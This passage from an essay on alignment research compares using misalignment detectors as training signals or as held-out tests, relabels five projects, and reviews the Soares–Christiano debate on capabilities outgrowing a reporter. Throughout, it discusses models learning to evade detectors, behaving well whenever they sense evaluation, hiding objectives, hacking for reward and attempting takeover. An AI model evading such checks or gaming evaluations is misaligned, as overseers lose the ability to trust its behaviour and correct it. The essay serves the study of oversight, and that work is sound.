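| Use of a detector | Train on its verdicts | Keep it as a held-out test, whose results never train the model | Prasad and colleagues used probes as the reward |
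| Subject of the questions | The world, such as where the diamond is | The model's aims | Marks and colleagues had teams search for a hidden objective |
| Measure of success | Average over many decisions, if the stakes are low | The chance of a single disaster | *Low probability estimation in language models* studies outputs too rare to sample |
| Cost of a report | Low enough to run on every training example | Possibly high, if only a few models need an audit | One team in the auditing game spent 31 researcher-hours on one model |
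| Models studied | Accurate predictors with nothing to hide | Models that conceal something | Roger and colleagues trained models to predict the vault's checks |

### Training on a detector or saving it for a test

Once developers train a model on a detector's verdicts, a good verdict may mean that the model is honest or that it has learned to get past the detector. Cundy and Gleave's models often learned to get past theirs, while Prasad and colleagues' model apparently didn't. A held-out test avoids this ambiguity, but if a model fails it, developers can only discard the model or change their methods.

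Suppose developers train 1,000 models and have a test that catches 90% of the misaligned ones and passes every aligned one. They can discard the models that fail, or train those models on the test until they pass. Assume that a third of the models trained on the test learn to evade it and the rest become aligned.

| Before testing | After discarding the failures | After training on the failures |
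|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 are misaligned | 910 models left, 10 misaligned (1.1%) | 1,000 models left, 40 misaligned (4%) |
| All 1,000 are misaligned | 100 models left, all misaligned (100%) | 1,000 models left, 400 misaligned (40%) |

When misalignment is rare, holding out the test is clearly better, and training on it does as well only if almost none of the 90 failures learn to evade it. When every training run goes wrong, the only models that pass a held-out test are misaligned ones it fails to detect, so training on the test, though risky, is the only option here that produces any aligned models.

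Christiano takes the bottom row seriously because he thinks very capable models might robustly learn to pursue whatever training rewards, however developers set up the details. In that case, developers with better detection would know they had a problem but still lack a good response to it. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

Held-out tests also tend not to stay held out. If a laboratory changes its training methods after every bad result and keeps whatever passes, it is using the test to select models, although far more weakly than gradient descent would. A behavioral test can also mislead even if nobody trains on it. Christiano points out that AI systems already know when people are evaluating them, so a model that wanted to be widely deployed would behave well in every evaluation. This limits what developers can learn from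 tools such as Petri (described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*), which uses AI agents to create test environments for other models.

A test that reads the model's internals doesn't depend on the model behaving well, but running it only after training might be too late. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its output for each input. Winer concludes that if someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, analyzing the finished network would be hopeless, so developers need to watch its structure as it forms. This supports observing training, but it doesn't show that developers should train on what they observe. They could still reserve the results for the final decision on whether to deploy.

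Matolcsi draws a related distinction between two uses of an estimated probability of catastrophe. Developers can cite it as the real risk, which requires it to be accurate, or they can try to lower it in training. Lowering it may be useful even if nobody believes the estimate, provided the model doesn't learn to lower the estimate without becoming less dangerous. A laboratory could do both with separate detectors, but the one kept out of training would have to rely on different evidence, or a model that learned to evade one might also evade the other.

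All of this depends on how common misalignment is and how readily training produces evasion. Either classification is compatible with any answer to those questions. ARC plans to train on estimates of deceptive failures, which are a clear case of a problem about the model's motivation. A developer who wants an honest reporter only to get a better reward would still need to keep some questions out of training to check whether it was honest.

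### Relabeling five projects

We can also test whether the framings matter by relabeling a project and asking whether its criterion of success would change.

ARC's current work is the same under either framing, because its central conjecture doesn't refer to rewards or motives. The conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, is that for every network there is a short explanation that lets an estimator do as well as random sampling. The estimator may run for as long as about 1/ε² runs of the network take, and its squared error may be at most ε² times the variance of the output, averaged over randomly chosen questions. If ε is 0.1, it has the time of about a hundred runs, and its squared error may be up to a hundredth of the variance. The estimator must also work from the network's structure, so if it tries a hundred inputs and the network outputs 1 for all of them, it may not assume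 that the network behaves the same way on inputs it hasn't tried.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) would also be nearly the same project under either framing. It trains detectors to flag cases that differ internally from trusted ones, so that people can investigate or discard suspicious training signals, and the detectors discriminate well on some tasks. Both framings require separating anomalous cases from normal ones. Only the tolerance for false alarms might change, since discarding some good training data does less harm than repeatedly shutting down a working system.

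The criterion for success does change for the hallucination project. Prasad and colleagues measured whether Gemma's claims were true. If Gemma's activations represent a wrong date and it states that date, the answer is an error by their measure. If the project were about whether a model reports what its activations represent, the same answer would be a success, and the researchers would need a way to tell ignorance from dishonesty.

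*AuditBench* is more useful under the motivation framing than under the outer alignment framing. Its investigator succeeds by naming a hidden behavior. Improving a reward would also require identifying the particular replies that show the behavior, which the benchmark's success rate doesn't measure.

OpenAI's confessions would also need a different test if their purpose were to improve the reward. Barak and colleagues judge them only by their honesty, but the test would then be whether the model's answers improved.

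Five hand-picked projects can't establish much, but the pattern makes sense. Work on explaining or flagging a model's computation comes early enough to serve either purpose, but researchers who measure the effect of a report have to decide what the report is for.

### Capabilities that outgrow the reporter

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, thinks the ELK program misses the hard part of alignment, whichever way ELK is classified. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he identifies the hard part as a "sharp left turn", a point at which a system's capabilities start to generalize far beyond its training while its alignment does not.

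Soares gives two reasons to expect a reporter to fail then. First, the new capabilities may not come from gradient descent. Human technology advanced much faster through culture than through genes, and an AI might likewise improve through its own discoveries, which would leave developers no easy way to correct it through training. Second, the AI's concepts might become unreadable very quickly. Soares compares the developers to someone who scans mammals' brains throughout evolution, decodes the visual cortex, understands hunger, and plans to correct the animals' motives once they are clever enough to understand reproduction. By then, the observer's tools may no longer work. To keep up, a reporter would have to decode an alien mind, which Soares suspects would itself take a very capable system.

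Christiano replied that he often considers capabilities that arise outside gradient descent, such as a model searching for good policies internally or inventing new ways of thinking. He thinks some of these are real problems, but aligning an internal search seems to him much like aligning gradient descent. He also expects a model that is aligned so far to try to stay aligned as it changes how it thinks, though it might fail, just as people might fail to align the AI systems they build.

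On the unreadable concepts, Christiano said that developers would update the reporter along with the model, rather than have a separate AI study a finished mind from outside. The problem, as he described it, is how to find a good reporter after one small step of training, given a good one before it. He asked Soares to describe a computation that stays accurate in new situations while the reporter attached to it does not. Christiano finds no obstacle that looks fatal when he tries such cases himself. A commenter objected that stating the problem concretely may be the hardest part, in which case people who work only on concrete problems will never reach it. Christiano answered that he was asking only for examples of particular plans failing in this way, not a formal statement, and that existing plans fail for more basic reasons first.

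Christiano is right that the objection is hard to use without an example. But he had no working reporter either, so his expectation that it would keep up with the model is also untested. Experiments offer only a hint about whether it would. Mallen and colleagues' probes recovered less of the truth on questions harder than those they were trained on, though the decline was gradual. Their models weren't acquiring new abilities during the experiments, so the result is little evidence about a sudden jump in ability.

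If Soares is right, building a better reporter for today's models is a poor use of effort, whether people want it for the reward or for detecting bad motives, and more researchers should study what happens to alignment when capabilities jump. If Christiano is right, researchers should keep proposing reporters and looking for specific models that defeat them. A sudden jump is less central to his more recent views. In *Returning to ARC*, he argues that nothing conceptually new has to happen between a model that hacks a company for reward and one that tries to take over a government. He would now devote the large majority of alignment work to building scientific understanding and a smaller share to fundamentally new methods such as ARC's.

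### Where the framings diverge

The classification matters most when choosing which models to study. To improve a reward, researchers can study an accurate predictor that has no motive to conceal what it knows. To study motivation, they need models whose answers depend on whether they expect to be checked, and experiments so far haven't isolated that dependence. Research on one kind of model provides little evidence about the other.

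The two framings also call for different questions, at least for now. The vault's owner needs to know about the diamond, while an auditor needs to know about the model's objective. ARC hopes to avoid questions about aims. Christiano says that its estimator would never report that a model is "trying" to take over. Instead, developers would ask how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something horribly wrong, and that probability would jump when a takeover attempt began. If this worked, questions about the world would serve both purposes, except where the takeover was so well hidden that an investigation would miss it, a case that Christiano accepts would need further work.

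People often mean different things by "worst case" when they contrast it with average success. A model that chooses when to attack can do well on average and still be disastrous, so research on motives has to consider rare inputs. A reward for low-stakes decisions only needs to be right on average over the plans that the trained system actually picks. But requiring a method to work for every possible predictor is equally strict under either framing. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an outside review of AI safety research, accordingly lists ARC's agenda as worst-case work, even though the estimator's error is averaged over questions.

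The difference over how much time and compute a method can use depends mostly on where the report is used. An audit before deployment can take days, but a monitor that looks for a schemer's attack in every conversation has to use about as little compute as a training signal. Matolcsi describes a version of anomaly detection that has to detect when a fast, untrusted model departs from a slow, trusted one, without taking longer than the fast model does. The choice between training and testing also depends on how common misalignment is and how easily models learn to evade.

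Whether the two framings lead researchers to study different models and ask different questions also depends on which claim about the model they accept. A researcher who thinks reporters merely generalize badly can study the same predictors, and ask the same questions about the diamond, as a colleague who wants a better reward. Their projects differ only if one of them thinks the model's answers serve an aim.
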